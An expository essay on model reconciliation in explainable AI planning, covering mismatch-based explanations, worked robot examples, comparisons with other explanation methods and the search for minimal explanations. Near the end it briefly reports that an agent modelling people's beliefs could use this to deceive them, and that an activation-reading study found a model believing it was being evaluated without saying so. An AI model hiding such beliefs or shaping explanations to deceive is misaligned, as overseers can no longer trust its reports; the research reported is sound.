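# Explaining only where an AI system's model differs from a person's

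## The idea and where it comes from

Model reconciliation explains the behaviour of an AI system (the agent) by telling a person only where the agent's model of a task differs from their own. A model is a set of beliefs about the situation, the available actions, the cost of each action and the goal, and any point on which the two models differ is called a mismatch. The idea comes from research on automated planning, the branch of AI that develops programs to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) presents it as an alternative to the full account, in which the agent lays out its reasoning in its own terms, whatever the person already knows.

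The standard example is a rescue robot. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a building after a disaster, with a robot inside and a human commander outside. Both started with the same blueprint, but collapsed walls have since opened some routes and rubble has closed others, and only the robot has seen the changes. The commander sends the robot to survey a distant room, and it heads for a corridor that the commander's map shows as blocked. The robot only needs to explain that the corridor is now clear, because that correction makes its route the best one on the commander's map too. It doesn't need to mention that rubble blocks the route the commander expected, because the corridor is better than that route even if both are open.

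Kambhampati (2020), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, describes a variant in which the robot has to report the opposite kind of change. Debris has closed the shortest route, so the robot takes another and explains its choice by telling the commander that the shortest route is blocked. The robot could also clear the debris and go where the commander expects, which would need no explanation but might take a lot of work. Which fact belongs in the explanation therefore depends on what the commander wrongly believes about the building, as well as on the building itself.

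### The argument and its premises

The case for explaining in this way runs as follows:

1. Behaviour puzzles a person when it is not what the person's own model predicts.
2. The puzzle has its source in a mismatch between that model and the agent's.
3. Stating the relevant mismatch removes the puzzle.
4. Whatever both already believe need not be said.
5. So an explanation can consist of the relevant mismatches and nothing else.

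The claim that surprise makes people ask for explanations is empirical. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, reports research suggesting that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. They also ask because they are curious about how something came about, with no other outcome in mind. And surprise is harder to predict than the planning theory supposes. Sreedharan and colleagues had 27 people judge a robot's routes in a map game, where participants lost a few points for requesting an explanation. Participants should have asked when the robot's route was not the best one on their own map, but around 40% of the time they did not. About a third of the time, they asked even though the route was already the best on their map. The researchers attributed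 the first result mostly to the limits of human inference. People who have not noticed that a better route exists have no reason to be surprised. The researchers attributed the second result to the caution that the scoring encouraged.

This approach makes the strong assumption that a plan puzzles a person because their model differs from the agent's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, give two separate reasons why a person may need an explanation: they have a different model, or they have less power to reason with the same one. A commander and a robot could hold identical maps of a very large building and still disagree about the shortest way through it, because the commander cannot compare thousands of routes. The robot then has no mismatch to point out. The basic theory excludes such cases by assuming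 that the person can find the best plan as well as the agent can. Sreedharan and colleagues note that one can relax this assumption by counting a plan as explained once its cost in the person's corrected model is within a fixed margin of the best plan's. This allows for a slightly careless planner, but does little for someone who cannot follow the plan at all and needs to ask follow-up questions or see a simplified version of the problem.

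If the person reasons perfectly, stating the right mismatch resolves their confusion almost by definition, since the agent picks corrections that make its plan come out best. But the person also has to accept those corrections. The agent can explain only from what it believes, which may be wrong, and Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to dispute a correction and get the agent to change its model instead. The agent must also be able to state its model. The 2017 paper assumes that both models exist in PDDL, a standard planning notation that lists the starting facts, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. It also assumes that the agent has the person's model. The paper presents this as a simplification that keeps the focus on generating explanations, and Sreedharan and colleagues concede that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head".

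Support for leaving out what both sides believe comes from the study of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. In an experiment that Miller describes, Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave people a police report about George, a youth charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Some participants believed that their listener already knew about George, while others believed that the listener knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants tailored their explanations to include abnormal factors they thought the listener didn't know about.

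Unnecessary detail can also do harm. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student, David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases, apparently because people assumed the extra facts were relevant. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been drawn at random. These experiments tested predictions, but Miller reasonably extends the lesson to explanations.

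However, the premise depends on the same assumption about reasoning. A commander may believe that the corridor is clear and that it leads to the room, but never have connected the two beliefs. Repeating them to the commander would then be useful.

### Three models, and the agent's guesses about two of them

"The person's model" can mean the person's own model of the task, including what the person can do, or the model that the person attributes to the agent, and the two can differ. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, distinguish both from the agent's actual model. In the rescue case, the commander thinks that the corridor is blocked and that the robot believes this too, and one sentence corrects both beliefs.

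Now suppose a firefighter has radioed the commander that the corridor is clear, but the commander does not know that the robot has also found this out. The commander's own map is right, yet the robot's turn into the corridor still looks odd, because a robot following the old blueprint would have gone another way. The commander already knows the corridor is clear, so the robot should explain that its map is up to date.

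People form their expectations of an agent from the model they attribute to it, and the planning researchers set out to correct that model. The agent cannot inspect it, so it works from an estimate. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* uses one symbol for both the attributed model and the agent's estimate of it, because the estimate is all the agent has. However, an explanation that fits the estimate perfectly may still miss what the person misunderstood.

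The agent also needs an estimate of the person's own model, at least when the two work together. If the robot's plan has the commander unlocking a door to which the commander has no key, the commander will object, and explaining more about the robot won't help. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that the robot cannot spot such an error directly, because it does not know what its estimate is missing. They propose that when an explanation fails to satisfy the person, the robot should conclude that its estimate of the person's model is wrong and ask for more information. Asking is sensible, but that conclusion is premature, since the explanation may also have failed because the robot misjudged what the person believes about the robot, or because the person could not follow the reasoning.

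### Why the full account is a soliloquy

Earlier planning programs mostly justified a plan within their own model, explaining that each action brings about a condition needed by a later action or by the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a "soliloquy". They accept that it can help an expert who is debugging the program and knows its workings. But they object that most people who deal with an agent hold a different model, so a justification within the agent's model may not address what bothers them.

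Their own example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who does not know about the toppling expects only three steps and thinks the tuck is pointless. The robot could prove step by step that its plan gets the block to the right place, and the person would agree, because the plan also works in the person's model, though with an unnecessary step. To understand why the three-step plan fails, the person needs only one correction to their model, that the robot cannot move until it has tucked its arm. The corrected model still omits the need to lower the torso, but that does not matter for this plan.

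The robot could instead share its entire model, which would include the reason. Kambhampati objects that in most realistic tasks this would take a lot of communication and, more importantly, a lot of effort for the person to understand. For example, a commander running a rescue operation does not want a list of every fallen wall.

### Foils, and what Miller's review adds

The three-step plan is a foil, the alternative a person expected or has in mind when asking "why this and not that?" Miller takes the word from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who calls what happened the fact and what did not happen the foil. The same question can have several foils. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", and then "because she was hot" is a good answer. If it means "rather than turn on the air conditioning", the same answer is useless, since being hot would explain either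 action.

Lipton argued that a foil usually makes explaining easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, an explainer only needs to point to the six legs. Eyes, wings and stingers matter only to someone who wants to know everything that makes a beetle a beetle. But people often leave the foil unstated, and the obvious default is to read "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?", which again requires giving all the causes of P.

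Planning researchers adopt something close to that default. Sreedharan and colleagues read a bare "Why this plan?" as "Why this plan rather than any other?" Their answers can stay short because they list corrections to the person's model rather than causes, and a rival plan that the person already thinks is worse needs no correction. The answer can be even shorter when the person asks about a single rival plan, or foil.

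Contrast is one of four findings that Miller draws from the literature. People also select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and they treat explanation as a social act, fitting what they say to what they think the other person believes. The fourth finding is that citing causes works better than citing probabilities. Sreedharan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that model reconciliation was, as far as they knew, the only method of explaining plans that was contrastive, selective and social.

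The method's claim to be social is the best supported, since it cannot start without some model of the person. Its claim to be selective is weaker. Miller describes people choosing causes under the influence of biases, such as a preference for abnormal ones, whereas the planning method looks for the smallest number of corrections. Several sets of corrections may tie for smallest, and Chakraborti and colleagues' 2020 survey cites a study in which people valued logically equivalent corrections differently. Also, Miller's evidence is mostly about how people explain things to one another. The claim that people will want the same from machines rests largely on Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them.

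### Older versions of the idea

In 1988, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had already given an account in which an explanation depends on what the listener knows. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) follows this account and borrows his example of Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not about asbestos needs to hear how the fibres lead to cancer, while someone who knows about asbestos but not about his job needs to hear where he worked. Similarly, the rescue commander lacks a fact about the situation, and the Fetch operator lacks a rule about what an action requires.

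Halpern and Pearl turn this into a definition. They represent what a listener knows as the set of situations that the listener considers possible. A fact explains an event for that listener if four conditions hold:

- The event happens in every situation the listener considers possible.
- In each of those situations where the fact is true, it is a sufficient cause of the event.
- No part of the fact would do the job alone.
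- The listener thinks the fact may be true but does not yet know it.

The idea of leaving out what both sides believe comes from the last condition. Oxygen helps cause every forest fire, but it cannot be part of an explanation for anyone who already knows it was there. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) keeps this dependence on the listener by defining explanation relative to the situations an agent considers possible.

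Halpern and Pearl's definition assumes an uncertain listener, so it doesn't cover the rescue commander, who has a false belief. If every map the commander considers possible shows a blocked corridor, ruling out some of them can't lead to a map with a clear one. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) credits Craig Boutilier and Verónica Becher with an account that covers this case. They used belief revision, the logic of giving up old beliefs to make room for new ones, to allow explanations that contradict what the listener believes. Halpern and Pearl's definition also has no speaker. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) starts from their representation of the listener and adds a speaker, drawing on research in linguistics and psychology about how people convey information in ordinary conversation.

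Programs that monitored a person's decisions and commented on the faulty ones go back at least to the early 1980s. WEST, a tutoring program by Richard Burton and John Seely Brown, taught basic mathematics and strategic thinking on the premise that students can learn from their own mistakes. In medicine, the HELP system checked treatment decisions and raised an alert when it detected a contraindication. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe addressed the related problem of what an advice program should do when a competent user prefers something else. Perry Miller's 1986 book on expert critiquing systems brought such work to a wider audience.

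These programs had an easier task in one respect, because they could compare the student's move or the doctor's prescription with their own knowledge. A robot that has just puzzled its commander must infer which of the commander's beliefs to correct, using only its own behaviour and perhaps a question from the commander.

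## Deciding whether stating a difference is enough

Before a robot works out which of its commander's beliefs to correct, it has to decide whether a correction is the right response. It could instead do what the commander expects, which needs no explanation but means extra work for the robot, or explain its reasoning in full, which takes the commander's time and attention. Each of these is better than a short correction in some situations.

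### Doing what the person expects

Behaviour is explicable if it already makes sense in the person's model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, require that the agent can carry out an explicable plan and that the plan's cost in the person's model is close to that of the best plan in that model. Such a plan may be far from the best in the agent's own model.

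Their lighter example is a Mars rover that, since an update, can hold all its samples at once. A Martian who has spied on the rover knows only an older, very cautious version, and believes it must collect and report on soil and rock before it photographs anything. Once in position, the rover only needs to take the picture, but meeting the Martian's expectations takes six actions, including emptying a store that isn't full. Explaining could also take a lot of work, since on some problems the rover would have to correct up to six of the Martian's beliefs.

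Sometimes the agent cannot do what the person expects. In a rescue demonstration from the same paper, the commander expects the robot to take a route through a passage that has since closed. The most explicable plan available is to clear rubble from another corridor and go that way, which still requires one sentence of explanation to report the closed passage. The robot can instead use a gap opened by a collapse, which avoids the clearing work but requires it to explain three changes to the map.

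Chakraborti and colleagues let the agent choose its plan and its explanation together. The plan must be the best one in the person's model once the person has heard the explanation. Among the pairs that satisfy this, the agent picks the one with the lowest total of

number of statements + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the agent's best plan).

α is the number of statements the agent would make to avoid one unit of extra plan cost. At zero, the agent tries only to keep the explanation short. If α is as large as the total number of mismatches, and plan costs differ by at least one unit, the agent always takes its own best plan. If several plans tie for best, it takes the one that needs the fewest statements. An agent that plans first and explains afterwards could miss that plan.

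Averages from the 27-player map game show how the choice shifts. The robot's best routes cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 statements. Compromise routes cost 8.5 and needed one, and routes that were already the best on the player's map cost 16 and needed none. Treating these as three options on a single map gives the following totals:

| Route | Statements | Extra cost | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.3 | Total at α = 1 |
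|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Best on the player's map | 0 | 10.5 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The robot should do what the player expects if α is below about 0.13, compromise if α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and take its own best route if α is above 0.5. The averages come from different sets of maps, so these thresholds only illustrate the method.

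The formula includes the burden on the agent but ignores the effort of the person who has to follow the explanation. This matters most for the compromise route, because players asked for explanations about as often when they saw it as when they saw the robot's best route. Both looked wrong on their maps. A compromise therefore shortens the explanation but doesn't prevent the interruption, and a formula with a fixed penalty for interrupting would choose it less often. The players also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other, so a single value of α will not suit everybody. Chakraborti and colleagues propose that the agent learn the value from each person it works with.

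Making the choice also takes time. On one bartending problem, the program needed 19 seconds when the two models differed on two points and more than an hour and a half when they differed on ten. But once a search is finished, the agent can reuse it for any value of α.

An AI system can also explain some of the differences through its actions. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) treats each statement to the person as an action with a cost, which the planner weighs along with the robot's movements. When each statement has a cost of 1, the robot takes its best route and states the smallest sufficient set of corrections. In another solution, the robot opens a door on its way. The person learns about the door from this action, so the robot only has to mention a blocked corridor. The researchers then replaced the requirement that the plan be the best one in the person's updated model with a penalty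 for any shortfall. The robot took the same route but no longer mentioned the corridor.

Explicable behaviour also leaves the person's false beliefs uncorrected, a drawback the formula omits. If a robot clears rubble to stay close to the route its commander expects, the commander doesn't learn that a gap has opened and may later send a rescue team the long way round. When new software allows a robot to make unfamiliar manoeuvres, Chakraborti and colleagues suggest revealing a few at a time and otherwise keeping to the old behaviour, so that the person can update their model gradually.

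### What other explanations assume about the listener

Outside planning, much of explainable AI deals with learned systems, such as a classifier that labels pictures or scores loan applications. Explanation methods differ in what the explainer has to assume about the listener. For example, suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to a woman who earns a good deal from overtime. She assumes that overtime counts as income, but the program counts only basic salary.

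Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on the prediction. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of one case, records the output for each and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the difference between this prediction and an average one among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players. Either method might report that income counted most against the applicant. She would get the same report whatever she believed, and it would mislead her, because by "income" she means a larger figure than the program uses. SHAP does compare her with the average applicant, but she didn't ask for that comparison.

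Language researchers nevertheless use these methods most. Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, cite a survey of more than 200 papers in which about 44% used feature attribution and fewer than 1% used counterfactuals. They also cite experiments in which highlighting the influential words gave people little or no help in predicting a language model's output.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as "with £4,000 more income you would have got the loan". The method chooses the foil, which is the alternative outcome used for comparison. That is safe enough when there are only two outcomes and the applicant obviously wanted the other one. A program that sorts insects and spiders has many possible outcomes. If it labels a picture as a beetle, the method might choose a fly as the closest alternative and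 point to the number of eyes, which doesn't help someone who expected a spider.

The person can instead supply the foil, the outcome they expected. Suppose an applicant asks why the bank refused her but approved her brother, who she believes earns less. Answering that question assumes she can put her expectation into words, although a program can also try to predict the choice a person would have made. But even the right foil may not be enough. If the explainer accurately answers that her brother's income is higher than hers, she will think the bank has mixed up their files.

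With model reconciliation, the bank would tell her that overtime does not count. This answer resolves the puzzle, but it requires the most knowledge about the listener, because the bank must first work out what she believes about its program. If she already knew the overtime rule and was wondering about something else, the answer wouldn't help her. A list of attribution scores requires no such guess, so it can be a reasonable fallback when the explainer knows nothing about the person asking.

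Explanations from mechanistic interpretability don't depend on what the listener expected. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the field as an attempt to reverse engineer a network's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The result is the closest thing to a full account of a learned system, but following it takes training, so the loan applicant couldn't use it.

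### How far researchers have got with full accounts

Elhage and colleagues started with simplified transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Theirs lacked some of the usual parts and had at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96. Nearly five years later, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) used a one-layer transformer to study an obstacle to reading a network like a program. A single neuron typically contributes to several features of the computation, so researchers first have to separate the features. Even then, the features pass information through a channel too narrow to keep them apart, and strong connections can appear between features that never act together. Anyone who treated those connections as meaningful would describe mechanisms that do no useful work.

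Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks fully in this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of the mechanisms has been hard to achieve, and that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have proved more tractable, and Anthropic builds monitors on them, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from complete understanding and towards work that researchers can test on current models.

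Difficulty was only part of the reason for Anthropic's shift. Lindsey gives two other reasons: people increasingly need to find out why models misbehave, and models are solving more problems without writing down their reasoning. Both make it more important to look inside the network, even if nobody can describe all of it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, so networks may be easier to read than they seemed. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues examined units that each represent one direction of a neuron's activity. They estimate that about 90% of these units have one main job and that they do not yet understand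 2–4%. Cammarata notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job. Even if they hold up, someone with a correct description of each of Qwen3-32B's more than one million neurons would still have to pick out the few that bear on a particular question.

### The case for leaving nothing out

Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that an explanation of a language model must be faithful to what the model does, and that it must be complete, because missing information distorts the truth. It must also take account of the user's mental model, meaning what the user already believes about language and the system. They worry about rationalization, in which people fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge of the world and mistake the resulting false account for understanding. They think this danger is especially great with language, because people read by intuition and readily assume that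 a program reads as they do.

The same worry applies to robots. The Fetch robot can justify its plan by telling its operator that it cannot move until it has tucked its arm, without adding that it might otherwise tip over. The operator may well assume that the rule keeps the arm from hitting door frames, and override it in a wide open hall to save time, causing the robot to fall. The explanation was true and made the plan look right, and the operator's guess was sensible, but the operator needed the reason for the rule to avoid the accident.

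The argument is better than the evidence for it, because Sevastjanova and El-Assady present a thought experiment and leave user studies for later. They cite work by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which explanations made people trust a program's predictions more even when the highlighting was random. That is a good reason to insist on faithful explanations, but the study didn't compare complete explanations with true but partial ones. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also say that users who are unwilling to change their beliefs may rationalize even a faithful and complete explanation.

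Taken literally, the requirement that an explanation be complete conflicts with the requirement that it fit the user. Sevastjanova and El-Assady describe a complete explanation as covering all the model's different properties, and no such explanation could fit a commander who has only ten seconds. They concede that completeness may sometimes be impossible, and they cite Miller's finding that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event.

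The conflict eases if the explanation can take place over several exchanges. Sevastjanova and El-Assady recommend building it from small units, asking questions to check what the user has understood, and adding detail or changing method when the answers reveal a misunderstanding. The explainer can then aim for completeness while using the user's beliefs to decide what to explain next. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also want explanations to highlight where the user's understanding of language differs from the model's behaviour. This is close to model reconciliation, so the two camps disagree more about when to stop explaining than about how to begin.

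They could also agree on a weaker standard, under which an explanation is complete if it omits nothing that would change what the listener concludes or does. Planning researchers already use a narrow version. Their "minimally complete explanation" is the smallest set of mismatches that, once stated, make the agent's plan the best one in the person's updated model. This is complete for someone who wants to know whether the plan is the right one, but it was incomplete for the Fetch operator, who was going to use it to decide when to skip the tuck.

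### Choosing by purpose

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a physician explains a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to the patient. The patient needs to decide what to do next, and the colleague may need to check the diagnosis.

Brevity matters a great deal to a user in the middle of a task, such as the rescue commander. If the behaviour the user expects takes little extra effort and the user's false belief could not affect anything else they are about to do, the agent can simply do what they expect. Otherwise it should state the mismatch. If the user has the right facts but cannot see what follows from them, the agent has to show part of its reasoning instead, for instance by comparing the effort the two routes take.

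Learners want to predict what the agent will do in situations they haven't seen. Explicable behaviour is the worst choice for them, because it confirms the model they need to change. A single correction is a good start, but the explainer should also give the reason for it, as with Fetch's arm, and a new case on which learners can test themselves. If they get that case wrong, the explainer learns what to cover next. Learners don't need to hear about parts of the system that wouldn't change their predictions.

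When a developer is debugging an agent, the agent's model may be the wrong one. If a robot reports that a corridor is blocked and the developer can see that it is clear, the mismatch shows where the fault is but not what caused it. The developer then needs a record of how the robot formed that belief and which later decisions relied on it, which means a full account of at least one part of the system. With a learned system, the developer also needs to guard against explanations that only look right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that feature attribution and several methods of analysing a network's internals can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its title refers to a study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans seemed to show it responding to human emotions.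 The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. A simple precaution is to run the same method on an untrained copy of the network and distrust any explanation that looks just as good there.

Stated differences are least useful to an auditor. Model reconciliation begins when behaviour surprises someone, but an auditor must also examine behaviour that surprised nobody, including any error that the agent and the auditor share. The agent also selects which differences to state, and Sreedharan and colleagues note that an agent able to model what people believe could use that ability to deceive them. Auditors therefore need evidence that the agent did not select. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to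 describe a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the snapshot from the description. The researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so they checked these findings with independent methods.

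## Choosing the smallest set of differences to state

An agent that has decided to state mismatches must choose which ones. In the simplest case, which is rare in practice, it knows both its own model and the person's exactly. It can then compute the smallest set of corrections that makes its plan the best one in the person's model.

### Turning models into sets

Each model describes a planning problem, which consists of the facts that are true at the start, the facts that should be true at the end, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects that make some facts true and others false. The cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinity if an action's preconditions do not hold when its turn comes or the plan does not reach the goal. A plan is optimal if no other plan costs less, so several plans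 can be optimal.

Chakraborti and colleagues compare two models by splitting each into features, one for every fact in the starting situation, every fact in the goal, and every precondition, effect and cost of every action. For example, "moving requires a tucked arm" is a feature, and so is "the corridor is clear at the start". Let A be the set of features in the agent's model and P the set in the person's model. The mismatches are the features that belong to only one of the sets, known as the symmetric difference and written A Δ P. Each is either a truth the person lacks or a false belief the person holds. A disagreement about the cost of an action counts as two mismatches, because the person has to drop the wrong cost and learn the right one.

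A model reconciliation problem consists of the two models and a plan that is optimal in the agent's model. An explanation is a set E of mismatches between the models. Hearing it changes the person's model from P to P Δ E, which removes the false beliefs in E and adds the missing truths. Since E contains only mismatches, every correction moves the person's model towards the agent's.

The 2017 paper first defined an explanation loosely, as any set of corrections that narrows the gap between the cost of the agent's plan and the cost of the best plan in the person's model. In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues required the gap to close completely, so that the person sees the plan as the best available and not just as one that works. Suppose the rescue commander wrongly believes that rubble blocks the robot's corridor and that a shorter corridor is open. If told only that the robot's corridor is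 clear, the commander will accept that the robot can get through but will still wonder why it didn't go the shorter way.

### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues judge explanations by several properties:

- An explanation is complete if the agent's plan is optimal in the person's updated model, P Δ E.
- It is concise if it contains few corrections.
- It is monotonic if it is complete and stays complete whatever else the person learns about the agent's model. Formally, the plan must be optimal in P Δ E′ for every set E′ that contains E and consists only of mismatches.

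Sreedharan and colleagues also consider how easily the agent can compute the explanation. They treat the number of corrections as only a first approximation of how hard an explanation is to follow.

School physics shows that an explanation can be complete without being monotonic. Newton's laws account for everything pupils are asked to explain, so teachers leave out the corrections from relativity until later. Doctors treating a patient over several months have more reason to want monotonic explanations, since each new detail could otherwise make the patient doubt what they heard before.

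The researchers compare four kinds of explanation. A plan patch states every mismatch that concerns an action in the plan. The full model difference states every mismatch there is. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest complete set, and a minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest monotonic set. They rate the four as follows, where "no" means that the explanation may lack the property, not that it always does:

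| Explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full model difference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

The full model difference is trivially monotonic because it leaves the person nothing more to learn. The plan patch can include details about the plan's actions that the person doesn't need, and it can omit mismatches elsewhere that made another plan look better. In the rescue example, "the corridor is clear" describes the starting situation, not what an action requires or does, so the plan patch would omit the one fact the commander needs. Rating the plan patch as concise is also generous, because in some of the researchers' experiments it contained nearly every mismatch.

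### The Fetch robot in full

Suppose that every action costs 1. The Fetch robot's plan for carrying the block, which includes tucking its arm, then costs 4, while the three-step plan that the person expects costs 3. The two models differ on three points:

- (a) moving requires a tucked arm;
- (b) moving requires a crouch, meaning a lowered torso;
- (c) tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

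All three are true in the robot's model and missing from the person's. Both models also contain a separate crouch action, which lowers the torso without tucking the arm. With three mismatches there are eight possible sets of corrections, including the empty one:

| Corrections stated | Best plan in the person's updated model | Its cost | Cost of the robot's plan | Complete? | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
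| None | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 | No | No |
| a | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| b | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | Infinite | No | No |
| c | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 | No | No |
| a, b | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | Infinite | No | No |
| a, c | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| b, c | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
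| a, b, c | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The only single correction that works is (a), so {a} is the minimally complete explanation. It isn't monotonic, because the robot's plan will look impossible if the person later learns (b), that moving also requires a crouch, without knowing that tucking lowers the torso. They will think the robot should have crouched separately before it moved.

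Adding (c) prevents this. Once the person knows that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso, learning about the crouch changes nothing. The set {b, c} is equally safe because the only remaining correction is (a), and the plan already includes a tuck. No smaller set is monotonic, so these are the two minimally monotonic explanations. The plan patch and the full model difference both consist of all three corrections, because every mismatch concerns moving or tucking.

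The 2017 and 2021 papers give only {b, c} as the minimally monotonic explanation, and Sreedharan and colleagues remark that the minimally complete explanation, {a}, is not a subset of it. But {a} is a subset of {a, c}, which is just as short. The choice matters if the robot explains in stages. It can start with (a), add (c) if the person wants to know more, and mention (b) last, and its plan will make sense throughout. If it mentions (b) before (c), the plan will seem impossible until it mentions (c).

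A better reason to prefer {a, c} is that {b, c} leaves the person believing that a plan that doesn't work is as good as the robot's. Someone who has heard only (b) and (c) thinks the robot must be crouching when it moves, and that either tucking or crouching will achieve this. The explanation meets the definition of completeness because the robot's plan ties for best, but the person might tell the robot to crouch and drive off with its arm out. The set {b, c} also doesn't answer "why didn't you just crouch?" Sreedharan and colleagues say that explaining why a plan beats every alternative covers questions about a particular foil that the person has named. A tie is an exception, because they require the agent's plan to be strictly better than the foil. Correction (a) is enough to answer the question, since crouching alone leaves the arm untucked.

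### Searching from the person's model and from the agent's

Checking all eight sets by hand is manageable, but each additional mismatch doubles the number. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore search for minimally complete explanations in order of size, starting from the person's model:

1. Test whether the agent's plan is optimal in the person's model as it stands. If so, no explanation is necessary.
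2. Otherwise, make each possible single correction and test the plan in each of the resulting models.
3. If none works, try pairs of corrections, then sets of three, and so on.
4. Stop at the first set that makes the plan optimal. It must be one of the smallest, because the search has already ruled out everything smaller.

For Fetch, the search tests the empty set and then single corrections until it reaches (a), which takes at most three. If some corrections are harder to convey than others, the designer can give each a difficulty score and test sets in order of total score, lowest first.

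Among sets of the same size, the search first tries corrections that concern an action in the agent's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the person. A correction that affects neither plan can't change which of the two looks better to the person. In the rescue building, the search would leave a wrongly marked staircase until later if it were on neither route. This ordering doesn't help with Fetch, where all three mismatches concern the robot's own actions.

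The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the other direction. It starts from the agent's model, in which the plan is optimal by assumption, and looks for the largest set of corrections that the agent can safely leave out. Leaving out a set is safe only if leaving out any part of it would also be safe. This speeds up the search, because once leaving out a set makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it.

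With Fetch, the robot can leave out (a) alone or (b) alone. Leaving out (c) alone makes the plan look impossible, so every larger set that includes (c) is also unsafe to leave out. For example, leaving out (b) and (c) gives a complete explanation, (a), but the person would be confused on learning (b). Leaving out (a) and (b) is unsafe because the person again prefers the three-step plan. The robot can therefore safely leave out only one correction, either (a) or (b), and has to state {b, c} or {a, c}. The search has to test only five of the eight models.

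### What the first experiments found

The 2017 experiments used three standard test domains: BlocksWorld, in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks; Logistics, in which it delivers packages; and Rover, in which it directs planetary exploration. The researchers created the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's, and ran four problems in each domain. The numbers of corrections were:

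| Domain | All mismatches | Plan patch | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the agent could leave out most of the mismatches. In Logistics it could leave out at most one, because nearly every deleted detail affected whether the plan was the best. How much an explanation can omit therefore depends on the task. It also depends on what people get wrong, which random deletions represent poorly because they removed some preconditions and effects from the person's model but never added false ones.

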